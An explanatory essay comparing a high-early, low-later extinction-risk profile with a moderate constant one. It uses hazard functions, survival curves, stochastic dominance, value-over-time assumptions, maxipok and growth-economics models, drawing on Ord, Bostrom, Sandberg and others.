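# High extinction risk now and low risk later, or moderate risk throughout: how to compare the two

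## What are the two patterns of risk, and how is risk over time measured?

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a stated period, such as a century or a millennium. A single probability for a long period doesn't show how the risk is spread over time. Humanity could face high risk for a short time and be nearly safe afterwards, or it could face a moderate risk that never goes away. Ethics, decision theory and the economics of growth are all relevant to which of these futures is preferable, especially when the total chance of survival is the same in both. Many authors use the term "existential risk" instead. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, for example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use it for extinction and any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Risk over time is calculated the same way for either term.

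Suppose that humanity runs a 30% risk of extinction in the coming century and a 1% risk in each of the nine centuries after that. This is a front-loaded profile. An even profile with the same chance of surviving all ten centuries has a risk of about 4.4% in each. The 30% and 1% are round numbers chosen for illustration, not forecasts.

To survive the millennium, humanity must survive every century, so its overall chance is the product of the chances for each century. On the front-loaded profile, the chance of survival is 0.70 in the first century and 0.99 in each of the other nine, which gives 0.70 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.639. On the even profile, it is 0.956 in every century, which gives 0.956¹⁰ ≈ 0.638 (the small gap comes from rounding the risk per century from 4.37% up to 4.4%). Either way, humanity has about a 64% chance of being alive after a thousand years.

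Adding the percentages from successive centuries would have been wrong, because a risk in the eighth century threatens humanity only if humanity survives until then. The sums would have been misleading, at 39% for the front-loaded profile and 44% for the even one.

### Hazard and the survival curve

Statisticians who study the lifetimes of patients or machine parts use a quantity that can be summed, called the hazard. For extinction, the hazard is the probability of extinction per unit of time, given survival until then. In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Sandberg (2017) applied these statisticians' methods to humanity as a whole. He doubted that anyone knows enough to draw up a sensible mortality table for the species, but he found the shapes of survivorship curves instructive.

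In his simplest model, the hazard comes from disasters of varying size that strike at random, at some average rate. A small fraction of them are large enough to kill everyone, and the hazard is the rate multiplied by that fraction. If one great disaster strikes per century on average, and one in a hundred is large enough to kill everyone, the hazard is 0.01 per century.

For small risks, the hazard is almost equal to the ordinary percentage. A 1% risk over a century corresponds to a steady hazard of 0.01005 per century. For large risks, the hazard is noticeably higher than the percentage, so a 30% risk corresponds to a hazard of 0.357. It has to be higher because it applies only to the chance that anyone is still alive, which shrinks during the century. A steady hazard of 0.30 would produce a risk of only 26% over the century.

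The cumulative hazard is the hazard added up over a period, or the area under the curve that plots hazard against time. The survival curve gives, for each date, the probability that humanity is still alive then. If h(s) is the hazard at time s and S(t) the chance of surviving to time t, one formula connects them:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

Here exp(−x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x, and the integral is the cumulative hazard from now until t. The formula is exponential because, in each brief interval, the chance that humanity has survived shrinks by a fraction equal to the hazard times the interval's length.

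In the ten-century example, the front-loaded profile has a hazard of 0.357 in the first century and 0.01005 in each of the next nine, for a cumulative hazard of 0.447. The even profile has a hazard of 0.0447 in every century, which also adds up to 0.447. Under both profiles, the probability of surviving all ten centuries is therefore e^(−0.447), or about 0.64.

The formula uses only the cumulative hazard, so two futures with the same total have the same probability of survival at the end of the period, however the hazard is spread within it. If the 30% century comes fifth or last instead of first, the chance of surviving all ten is still 64%. Sandberg likewise observes that, seen from a later date, it does not matter when a single dangerous event happened, as long as the timing changes neither the size of the risk nor the hazard that follows. If delay makes the event safer or more dangerous,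 the total changes and the two futures no longer have equal odds of survival.

Before the end of the period the two profiles look very different. The chance that humanity is still alive runs as follows.

| End of century | Front-loaded profile | Even profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 91.4% |
| 4 | 67.9% | 83.6% |
| 6 | 66.6% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 65.2% | 69.9% |
| 10 | 63.9% | 63.9% |

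On a logarithmic scale, the even profile is a straight line because its steepness equals the hazard, which is constant. The front-loaded profile drops steeply for one century and then stays almost level until the two lines meet.

If humanity survives the first century, it has a 91% chance of surviving the other nine under the front-loaded profile and a 67% chance under the even profile. Under a constant hazard, the expected remaining lifetime is the same after five or fifty centuries as it was at the start.

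The fossil record offers some precedent for a constant hazard. The biologist van Valen proposed in 1973 that species within a family of organisms die out at a steady rate. Arnold, Parker and Hansard (1995) found that a slowly rising hazard fitted the foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures, somewhat better. Their hazard was 0.08 per million years for a species one million years old and 0.17 for one forty million years old. Sandberg discusses both results and concludes that the survival of species in nature is roughly exponential, as it would be under a constant hazard. This record is evidence about natural dangers and is hardly any guide to those that people create, such as weapons.

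### Three meanings of "the same risk"

The ten-century example matches its two profiles by giving them the same chance of survival to a fixed date, which requires only that their cumulative hazards up to that date be equal. Their chances of survival beyond it can still differ. If the risks of 1% and 4.4% per century continue, the chance of lasting twenty centuries is 58% on the front-loaded profile and 41% on the even one. Matching the profiles at a different end date would have required different numbers.

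Two futures may instead have the same probability of indefinite survival, which requires the same cumulative hazard over all future time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this probability is above zero only if the cumulative hazard is finite. A constant hazard, however low, adds up without limit, so a permanent risk of 1% per century leaves no chance of indefinite survival, just as a 4.4% risk does. The hazard has to keep falling, and fast enough for the total to be finite. If it halves every hundred years after the 30% century and one century at 1%, the hazard after the 30% century adds up to about 0.02, and humanity has a roughly 69% chance of surviving indefinitely. If the hazard fell only in proportion to 1/(1 + t), where t is the time from now, the chance would still be zero, even though the hazard would fall for ever.

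"Indefinitely" needs a qualification, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only human-made catastrophes and leave out the natural ones that would eventually end humanity. They cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000. A risk that low hardly affects a comparison over ten centuries.

The remaining possibility is equal expected length. Expected length is the probability-weighted average number of centuries humanity survives, and it equals the area under the survival curve. If the hazard is constant, it is one divided by the hazard. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses this rule to calculate that people would live around 1,400 years on average if they kept for life the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country (about 0.07%). An even profile that continued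 forever at 4.4% per century would have an expected length of about 22 centuries.

Two risk profiles can be equal on one of these measures and unequal on another. The two profiles in the ten-century example give the same chance of survival to the thousandth year. If their later rates of 1% and 4.4% continue forever, they also give the same chance of indefinite survival, which is zero. But the even profile has the greater expected length within the ten centuries, while the front-loaded profile has the greater expected length if those rates continue forever. So a claim that two futures are "equally risky" is incomplete without the measure and the period.

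### State risk and transition risk

The two profiles correspond roughly to two kinds of risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a dangerous condition, while a transition risk, or step risk, arises once, when humanity moves from one condition to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Toby Ord took it up in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, credits Bostrom with the idea but notes that some mentions are older.

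Asteroids are the entry's example of a state risk. Unless people learn to deflect them, the chance that one of a given size will have hit the Earth grows with each year of exposure, so it is higher by 2030 than by 2029. The entry's example of a transition risk is advanced AI. On that view, the danger begins when humanity starts to create such systems, and its size does not generally depend on how many years the transition takes.

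A lasting vulnerability produces an even profile because it contributes the same hazard in every period. The survival curve falls at a constant proportional rate unless someone removes the cause. A transition concentrates all its hazard in a short time. Sandberg treats it as an impulse that immediately multiplies the survival curve by a fixed factor, such as 0.70 for a 30% risk. The curve then falls at the rate set by the new condition. If that condition is much safer than the old one, the profile is front-loaded.

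Bostrom's 2026 paper illustrates the two patterns with a medical analogy. A patient with advanced heart disease can have a bypass operation, with a considerable risk of dying during surgery but many healthy years if it succeeds, or go untreated, with a small daily risk that accumulates. Bostrom is writing about the development of superintelligent AI, but the analogy also applies to other risks. The patient's two options don't offer equal odds of survival, because the disease will kill within months if untreated, and its daily risk grows. The ten-century example gives both patterns the same overall chance of survival so that we can judge the timing of the risk separately from its total size.

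Kinds of danger correspond only loosely to risk profiles. A transition is followed by safety only if it lowers the background hazard. If an otherwise vulnerable humanity survives a dangerous experiment but learns nothing protective from it, it remains as vulnerable as before. There may also be more than one transition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a "Russian roulette" model, due to the economist Charles Jones, in which technological progress is a series of experiments that each carry some chance of catastrophe. If such experiments came at a regular pace with similar risks, the risk would be roughly even from century to century.

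State risks can also be concentrated early. If a dangerous condition lasts a hundred years and then ends, the hazard is high at first and low later, without any single dangerous step. Ord sees the present in a similar way. In an interview with Fitch, he compared humanity since the atomic bomb to walkers on a narrow ledge who must cross a uniquely dangerous stretch and cannot just step back from it. The hypothesis that the danger will soon fall to a very low level and stay there is called the "time of perils".

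The source of a danger is therefore an unreliable guide to its risk profile. According to the EA Forum entry, natural risks tend to be state risks and man-made ones transition risks, and since man-made risks make up by far the larger share, most of the total probably comes from transitions. The link between man-made and transition risks is weak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model man-made danger first of all as a state risk that depends on humanity's level of technology, and they list a widespread ability to engineer pathogens among the features that make a level dangerous. But in slides for a January 2025 talk on the paper, they give a frontier virology laboratory as an example of transition risk. The same science can thus produce a one-off danger while researchers are making a discovery and a standing danger once many people know how to use it, so a survival curve for biotechnology would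 need a drop for the first and a slope for the second.

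## If the chance of survival is the same, does it matter when the risk comes?

When the odds of surviving a whole period are equal, later risk is better than earlier risk. In the ten-century example, the people of the eleventh century are equally likely to exist under both profiles, so the difference lies in the thousand years before them. If humanity dies out in the eighth century rather than the first, it gets about seven more centuries of life. This advantage of later risk holds under very weak assumptions, but it is small. If a long future follows the thousandth year, a tiny improvement in the odds of reaching that future is worth more.

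Showing either point requires a way to add up value over time. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents humanity's future as a curve. Its height at time t, v(t), is the value of humanity at that moment, which for a classical utilitarian would be all the happiness at that time minus all the suffering. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve. This assumes that value is at least roughly a quantity and that every contribution to it can be assigned to a particular time. Many ethical theories fit these assumptions, including those that value art or knowledge as well as wellbeing. A theory that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not, because the value of one century then depends on who lives in the others.

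Ord's curve describes a single outcome. To compare risky futures, multiply v(t) by S(t), the chance that humanity is still alive at that time, and add up the results:

expected value = ∫₀^∞ v(t) S(t) dt

### The proof

Let T be the date at which the two profiles reach the same probability of survival, and suppose the hazard after T is the same under both. The value function v(t) is also the same under both and is never negative.

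After T, the two survival curves coincide. The chance of being alive at a later date t is the chance of reaching T multiplied by the chance of surviving from T to t. The second factor depends only on the hazard after T. It equals S(t)/S(T), a standard rule of survival analysis that *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) sets out.

Before T, the even profile has the higher survival curve. Its cumulative hazard rises in a straight line from zero to the total at T. The front-loaded profile's cumulative hazard reaches the same total but rises steeply at first and then flattens, so it is higher between zero and T, which means the chance of still being alive is lower.

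The difference in expected value is therefore

∫₀ᵀ v(t) [S_even(t) − S_front(t)] dt ≥ 0

Neither v(t) nor the bracket is ever negative, so their product cannot add up to less than zero. The even profile is therefore at least as good, and it is strictly better if humanity has any value during the time when the curves differ. This holds whether value rises, falls or fluctuates, and at any discount rate, because discounting only multiplies v(t) by a positive number. The proof fails if some centuries are worse than extinction, or if the two hazards differ after T.

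Decision theorists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another in this sense if, for every size of prize, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, and a better chance for at least one size. Here the prize is how long humanity lasts.

Dominance in the example means that if we order a thousand possible futures under each profile from shortest to longest, the future at every position is at least as long under the even profile. The 300 shortest all end in the first century under the front-loaded profile, but end at various times during the first eight centuries under the even one. The next sixty or so end between the second century and the tenth if the risk is front-loaded, and in the ninth or tenth if it is even. The remaining 640 outlast the millennium under both profiles and have the same prospects afterwards. Anyone who would always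 rather humanity lasted longer should therefore prefer the even profile, however much they like or dislike gambles.

### The price of moving risk forward

The same reasoning gives a price for small changes. Take a small hazard d that threatens humanity at date b and move it to an earlier date a. The survival curve stays the same before a and after b. Between the two dates it is lower by a fraction of almost exactly d, so the loss is

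loss ≈ d × ∫ₐᵇ v(t) S(t) dt

Moving a hazard of size d from a later century to an earlier one reduces expected value by d multiplied by the value humanity can expect to realise between the two dates. Under the even profile, humanity can expect to complete about 7.2 of the first nine centuries. Moving a hazard of 0.01 from the tenth century to the first therefore reduces expected value by 0.072 of a century, or about seven years. Moving it from the second century to the first gives a loss of only about one year.

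The formula includes nothing that happens after b. As long as the total hazard stays the same, rearranging the risk before b doesn't change humanity's prospects after b, however good they are.

*On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers a close parallel in which every kind of progress happens a year early. If extinction also came a year earlier, humanity would live through the same sequence of years except for one at today's quality of life. In that case, the whole trajectory moves together with its end. When only the danger moves, every century keeps its date and its value, and the loss comes from the years between the danger's old and new dates.

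### The ten-century example in numbers

Suppose that every century is worth the same and counts only if humanity survives to its end. The expected number of centuries that count is then the sum of the chances of surviving to the end of each one. This sum is 7.88 for the even profile (0.956 + 0.914 + … + 0.639) and 6.69 for the front-loaded profile (0.700 + 0.693 + … + 0.639). Front-loading the risk therefore reduces the expected number by 1.19 centuries, or 119 years.

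Counting part-centuries makes little difference. The totals rise to 8.06 and 6.86, and the loss becomes 1.20. Putting the 30% century last, after nine centuries at 1%, would be better than the even profile. Humanity could then expect to complete 9.20 centuries, with the same 64% chance of surviving all ten.

Changing when the risk comes can shorten humanity's survival during the millennium by at most 3.6 centuries on average. This would happen if the entire 36% risk moved from the last moment of the millennium to the first, giving humanity a 36% chance of missing all ten centuries.

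How much this matters depends on how long humanity could expect to last after the tenth century. Ord notes that most species in humanity's position could expect about 10,000 more centuries. If the same is true of those who survive the tenth century, each percentage point added to the chance of surviving the millennium adds 100 expected centuries. Dividing 1.19 by 10,000 gives 0.000119, so front-loading the risk is better once it raises that chance by about 0.012 percentage points. Lowering the first century's risk from 30% to about 29.987% would be enough.

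The break-even point for other lengths of future follows by the same division.

| Expected centuries after the tenth | Gain in survival that makes up for front-loading |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.12 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.012 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.000012 percentage points |

The last row corresponds to the roughly one billion years that the Earth will remain habitable, by Ord's figure. The top row is roughly how long humanity could expect to survive if the risk stayed at 1% per century for ever. An expectation of 10,000 centuries requires a risk about a hundred times lower, so the small numbers in the table apply only if the later world is very safe. If later centuries are worth more than earlier ones, the gain needed is even smaller than the table shows.

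Ord relies on this difference of scale when he models existential risk. He treats all the risk "in our time" as if it came now, and says this is fairly accurate as long as the period is less than one percent of humanity's future. Ten centuries are 0.1 percent of 10,000 centuries. His simplified model gives the front-loaded and even profiles exactly the same value, and the error from ignoring the difference in timing is slight.

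### Delay, risk and maxipok

In *Astronomical Waste*, an older paper, Bostrom (2003) weighed time against survival in much the same way. He estimated how many potential lives would be lost if humanity settled space later than it could. His estimate was for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has perhaps 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay. For minds simulated on advanced computers, he put the loss at about 10²⁹ lives per second.

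Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space quickly, even though numbers like these seem to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could change the date of settlement by only years or decades, so a delay would lose a minute fraction of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For a utilitarian who counts all future lives, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from never expanding into space, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out, but Bostrom was writing about the loss from delay.

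At his rate of exchange, cutting the risk by about 0.000012 percentage points would make up for 119 years of delay, which matches the last row of the table. On his assumptions, the timing of risk should matter even less than this. A delay loses years of a civilisation spread across galaxies, whereas early extinction, if the odds of long-run survival are equal, loses only the centuries before that, when civilisation is smaller.

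This conclusion depends on counting people who do not yet exist. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who would exist anyway count. Bostrom estimated that, on this view, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the about six billion people then alive. He considered this a very large disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, unless people already alive might survive to enjoy the settlement of space. Without that possibility, the vast future that makes the interim loss look trivial does not count, so the timing of risk within living people's lifetimes becomes important.

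Bostrom has also expressed the priority of reducing existential risk as a rule called maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The front-loaded and even profiles tie under maxipok because they offer the same chance of an OK outcome. The dominance result can break the tie in favour of the even profile.

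Maxipok gives the wrong answer about timing only when front-loading improves the odds of survival very slightly. If there are 10,000 centuries to come and front-loading adds 0.005 percentage points, maxipok favours it, even though the better odds add half a century to the expected future and the early risk removes 1.19 centuries. Once the gain passes 0.012 points, front-loading is also better in expected value. Nobody can estimate extinction risk to a hundredth of a percentage point, so with a future this long the mistake would hardly ever matter in practice. If the expected future is only 100 centuries, the range of gains for which maxipok is wrong is a hundred times wider, which makes it a much poorer guide to timing.

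### Is the chance of survival all that matters?

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) objects to maxipok on different grounds, mainly that actions can change how good the future will be as well as whether there is one. In the paper's main example, small terrorist groups have gained weapons that could kill everyone, and governments could remove a 1% risk of extinction this century by forming a strong world government. That government would permanently reduce diversity and entrench authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If a free future is worth 100 units, refusing has an expected value of 99 and accepting has a value of 95, yet following maxipok would mean forming the world government.

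The paper expresses the point as a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. For an action x and a baseline b, the change in expected value is

(P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, and the part after it is its trajectory impact. Maxipok is safe if trajectory impact is always comparatively small. This would be true if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, an assumption the paper calls Dichotomy.

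Forethought examines several defences of Dichotomy. One is that any decent civilisation will eventually converge on a near-best society, but an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Another is that value has a low upper limit that most surviving civilisations would approach. But badness seems to have no similar limit, so futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are. A third is that the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than ordinary ones. Forethought takes no position on whether this is true, but even if it is, groups with different values might divide up space between them, and the total value could fall anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum.

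One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version on the EA Forum, objected that maxipok is only a rule of thumb, as Bostrom himself had said, and that people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. The same reader suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most ways of permanently locking in a worse future might leave it less than a tenth as good, in which case they would count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another reader pointed out that rival powers could agree to avoid ending the world much more easily than they could agree on which values to make permanent.

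The world-government example shows that maxipok can fail, but it does not show that the timing of a risk matters. If the catastrophe is extinction within the ten centuries, P is 64% under both profiles. K is also the same, because survivors have had the same ten centuries and face the same future. Both halves of the formula are therefore zero, even though the even profile has 1.19 more expected centuries. The formula leaves out this difference because it gives no value to futures in which the catastrophe happens. If humanity goes extinct within the millennium, it first completes an average of 4.1 centuries under the even profile and 0.8 under the front-loaded one. Multiplying that 3.3-century gap by the 36% chance of extinction gives the 1.19.

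Forethought's objection is relevant to timing when the pattern of risk affects the world that survivors inherit. A short, acute danger might lead governments to adopt emergency powers and never give them up. Centuries of moderate danger might produce the same result more slowly, or give people time to design better institutions. Forethought recommends postponing some irreversible decisions, for example through a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. Small effects of this kind would matter more than the interim loss. With a 64% chance of reaching a future of 10,000 centuries, permanently reducing that future's value by about 0.02% would lose as much expected value as moving all the risk to the start.

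## What changes if some centuries are worth more than others?

When both profiles carry the same total risk and no century is worse than extinction, the even profile is at least as good as the front-loaded one. The size of this advantage depends on which centuries are worth most. In the ten-century example, it is about 18% if every century has the same value, 4% if value doubles each century, and 32% if value halves each century.

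The value of early centuries affects the comparison more because the two survival curves differ most at the start. At the end of the first century, humanity is 26 percentage points more likely to be alive under the even profile. The gap is 13 points after five centuries, 2 points after nine and zero after ten. The even profile's lead is the sum of each century's value multiplied by the gap at its end. Extra value in the first century therefore increases the lead by about a quarter of that amount, while extra value in the tenth doesn't change it.

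If value doubles each century, the tenth century holds half of all the value in the millennium, and humanity has the same 64% chance of completing it either way. Measured in first-century units, the expected values are about 685 for moderate risk throughout and 661 for high early risk. That lead of 24 is only about 4%, but in absolute terms it is much larger than the lead of 1.19 when every century is worth the same.

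### The main value functions

The same calculation works for any pattern of value.

| Value of successive centuries | Even profile's advantage |
|---|---|
| Halving (1, ½, ¼, …) | 32% |
| Constant (1, 1, 1, …) | 18% |
| Doubling up to 16, then constant | 12% |
| Linear (1, 2, 3, …) | 12% |
| Quadratic (1, 4, 9, …) | 8% |
| Cubic (1, 8, 27, …) | 6% |
| Doubling throughout (1, 2, 4, …) | 4% |

The usual benchmark assumes that every century is worth the same, so the value of the future is proportional to its length. Ord gives two reasons why later centuries might be worth more. Lives could become much better, since people's best experiences are far better than their average ones. Civilisation could also become much larger, since the Milky Way has more than 100 billion planets, although people disagree about how much value the extra size would add.

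In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a 2023 report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán compares several patterns of growth. He takes linear and quadratic growth from earlier models. Under linear growth, value rises by the same amount each century. Cubic growth describes expansion into space. A civilisation that spreads in every direction at a constant speed fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, so its value does too if every region is worth the same. Muñoz Morán admits that even expecting the next century to be worth eight times as much as this one is optimistic.

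Exponential growth adds a fixed percentage each period. Ord shows that it could result from a long series of small improvements that each made progress 1% faster. He is unsure whether humanity's value has ever grown this way, though it probably has if value is proportional to population.

Muñoz Morán prefers a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a cap, because humans can reach only a limited amount of matter in an expanding universe. Its formula is

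v(t) = c / (1 + ((c − s)/s) e^(−γt))

where s is the starting value, c the cap and γ the growth rate. The row of the table in which value doubles up to 16 is a crude version of this.

If value per century grows exponentially without a cap, expected value can be infinite. When the risk settles at r per century, the total is finite by Muñoz Morán's test as long as value eventually grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − r) per century. At a risk of 1% per century, growth of slightly more than 1% per century breaks this condition. Linear and cubic growth always meet it because their percentage growth falls towards zero.

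### If the early centuries are bad

The even profile loses its advantage if enough of the early centuries are worse than extinction. Suppose the first three are worth −1 each and the other seven are worth +1. The expected value is then 2.535 for the front-loaded profile and 2.394 for the even one, a difference of about 0.14. The front-loaded profile's value is higher because it carries a greater risk of extinction in the first century, which would prevent most of the bad period.

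The early period has to be very bad for the even profile to lose its lead. If only the first two centuries are valued at −1, the even profile is still ahead, by 4.14 to 3.91. If only the first century is bad, it must be about 3.6 times as bad as each later century is good.

On the utilitarian version of Ord's curve, a century is bad overall if it contains more suffering than happiness. Widespread human misery could make that true, and so could animal suffering, if animals count. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, an EA Forum discussion, readers of Ord's work suggested replacing "humanity" with a word such as "sentientkind". If the lives of the animals people keep contain much more suffering than happiness, a century could be bad overall even if most human lives in it were good. This possibility is a reason to count animals, but it doesn't show that the present century is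 bad. Ord mentions a present with negative value only as an exception to some of his results, and Muñoz Morán leaves negative value for later research.

For someone who expects three bad centuries, improving those centuries is a better option than early extinction. If the risk is spread evenly, making the third century good would add about 1.75 to expected value, roughly twelve times the 0.14 gain from front-loading the risk.

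### Discounting later centuries

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Value that halves each century is equivalent to constant value discounted at about 0.7% a year. Economists have two good reasons to discount money. People can invest money they receive early, and later recipients will probably be richer and gain less from each dollar. As Ord points out, neither reason applies to v(t), which measures value itself.

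Extinction risk is also a reason to give later benefits less weight, and the expected value formula already accounts for it by multiplying v(t) by the chance that humanity is still alive. Discounting v(t) for the same risk would count it twice.

That leaves pure time preference, which treats a benefit as less important simply because it comes later. Ord rejects this, as do most moral philosophers and the economists Pigou, Ramsey and Harrod. He also cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when others, such as their children or future generations, would receive benefits.

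In the ten-century example, discounting can raise the even profile's advantage to at most 37%, which is its advantage when only the first century counts. Discounting has a much larger effect on how much extra safety would make up for front-loading. With 10,000 equally valuable centuries still to come, lowering the first century's risk from 30% to about 29.987% was enough. If value halves each century, that risk has to fall to about 7%, because all the centuries after the tenth are then together worth at most 0.2% of the first, and a better chance of reaching them adds almost no value.

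### Growing value and lasting safety

The value function matters more when the later risks differ. Suppose the risk stays at 1% per century forever in the front-loaded profile and 4.4% in the even one. The front-loaded profile is then worth about 3.2 times as much as the even one if every century has the same value, 14 times as much if value grows linearly, and about 280 times as much if it grows cubically. The ratio rises because the lower risk gives humanity a much better chance of surviving until the most valuable centuries.

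Muñoz Morán finds the same pattern when he calculates the benefit of reducing extinction risk. His model applies the expected-value formula year by year. In one example, extinction risk is 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year afterwards. If the universe lasts 10,000 years, humanity can expect about 5,117 years of life. Halving the risk for the first five years raises this to about 5,145, a gain of nearly 29 years.

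He then combines five value functions with four patterns of risk. The table gives the benefit of an action that removes one ten-thousandth of the existing risk for five years. The unit is the value of one year of the world as it was in 2023.

| Pattern of risk | Constant | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
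| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Slowly falling | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

If every century has the same value, the action is worth about four hours of the present world under constant risk and three days in a time of perils. If value grows cubically, it is worth four months under constant risk and 54,600 years in a time of perils. Growth adds much less under constant risk because humanity is unlikely to survive until the later, more valuable years.

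In a time of perils, the benefit is about 6 million times larger if the value of each century grows cubically instead of staying constant. The report's text gives 11 million, but its table and formulas support the lower figure. Under the formulas, when the risk per century is a small constant r, a future with cubic growth is worth about 6/r³ times one with constant value, which is 6 million times when r is 1%.

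A second dangerous period reduces most of the results by about a fifth. The exception is an action whose effect lasts 2,000 years, which is worth more with two dangerous periods because it makes both safer. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions would keep their effect for more than 50 years.

The odds of survival differ between these patterns of risk, so the table cannot show whether early or late risk is better when total risk is the same. It does show how much the value of reducing risk now depends on assumptions about the distant future. Muñoz Morán warns that very little data supports those assumptions.

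### Value that depends on development

In the calculations so far, a century's value depends only on its date, so the fifth century is worth the same under either profile. But if value comes from technology, institutions or moral progress, it depends on how far humanity has developed. A risky advance in the first century could then bring forward both the danger and the more valuable centuries.

Suppose each century is worth 1 before such an advance and w afterwards. Under the front-loaded profile, humanity takes a 30% risk in the first century and gets the higher value from the second century onwards. Under the even profile, it reaches that level only at the end of the tenth. The expected values are 0.70 + 5.99w for the front-loaded profile and 7.88 for the even one, so front-loading is better if w is more than about 1.2. If the even profile takes five centuries to reach the advance instead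 of ten, w has to be more than about 1.48. The dominance result doesn't apply here, because the same century now has a different value in each future.

An advance would need to improve the quality of life by only 20% to justify a 30% risk of extinction, if it came nine centuries early and humanity's later risk stayed the same.

Ord studies smaller changes of this kind, which he calls advancements. An advancement moves the whole curve of value earlier by a short time δ, so humanity skips a period of length δ at the present value v₀. What humanity gains in return depends on whether its end also comes earlier.

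If an asteroid or the death of the sun will end humanity on a fixed date, bringing progress forward by δ removes a period at the present value, v₀, and adds one at the final value, v_end. Total value changes by approximately (v_end − v₀)δ. If humanity's own development causes the end, for example through the invention of a dangerous technology, the end comes earlier too. Humanity then only loses the skipped period, as in the earlier example of progress coming a year early. The change is about −v₀δ, which is a loss unless the present is worse than extinction.

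In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord combines the two cases. If p is the probability that the end date is fixed, advancing progress is good in expectation when p × v_end is greater than v₀. If humanity's final years will be ten times as good as the present, p only needs to be above 10%. Ord considers this a promising defence of faster progress but leaves open which kind of end is more likely.

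There are also intermediate cases, where progress might bring forward the dangers that people create but not natural ones. It might also let humanity avoid some of the risk in the period it skips, in which case an advancement can be good even if all the later risk comes sooner.

In practice, advancements are probably tiny. Ord estimates that moving humanity ahead by a year might take roughly a year's work by everyone alive. Bringing better centuries forward by several hundred years would be a far larger advancement than those his formulas describe.

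### When more wealth adds less and less

Even a very large advance may be worth little if people gain less and less from being richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates how much extinction risk a planner acting for everyone's welfare would accept in return for faster growth. In the model, the faster growth comes from AI that does all economically valuable work better than people and takes over the main decisions. This AI might raise consumption growth from 1.75% a year to as much as 40%, but without it there is no extinction risk from AI.

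They measure the value of consumption with a standard formula:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

Here C is consumption as a multiple of a minimum level at which life has zero value, and θ controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, which rises without limit. When θ is above 1, value cannot exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. The limit is 2 if θ is 1.5, and 1 if θ is 2.

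With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of 45% if θ is 1. This falls to 0.28% if θ is 1.5 and to about 0.001% if θ is 2. The paper's text gives the figure for 1.5 as 0.0028%, apparently because Growiec and Prettner added a percent sign to the table's probability of 0.0028. They prefer values of θ above 1, which most of the studies they cite support.

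The very low figures also depend on how rich people already are in the model. The results imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. If θ is 1.5, people this rich already have 99.5% of the highest possible value, so growth can add very little. If consumption started at only 100 times the zero-value level, the same formula would allow a risk of about 6%. The limit on value is therefore a strong reason against gambling for wealth only if people are already close to it.

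Growiec and Prettner also consider a lasting danger whose yearly hazard rises with consumption towards a ceiling. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts a ceiling of 1.7% a year if θ is 1, but only about 0.009% a year if θ is 1.5.

A planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less immediate risk, but the limit on lasting hazards tightens much more. With θ = 1.5 and growth of 20%, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% a year cuts the acceptable immediate risk from 0.25% to 0.08%, or to about a third. It cuts the acceptable lasting hazard from 0.008% to 0.00015% a year, or to about a fiftieth. The second limit falls further because a lasting hazard keeps reducing the chance of reaching later years, and the patient planner gives those years much more weight.

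A society whose extra wealth adds less and less value may also choose to become safer. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes growth models by Jones (2016) and Aschenbrenner (2020) in which people give up some growth for a better chance of survival as they become richer. The faster the value of extra consumption falls, the more they shift towards safety. The value function therefore helps to determine the hazard in these models, so choosing the two separately would be a mistake.

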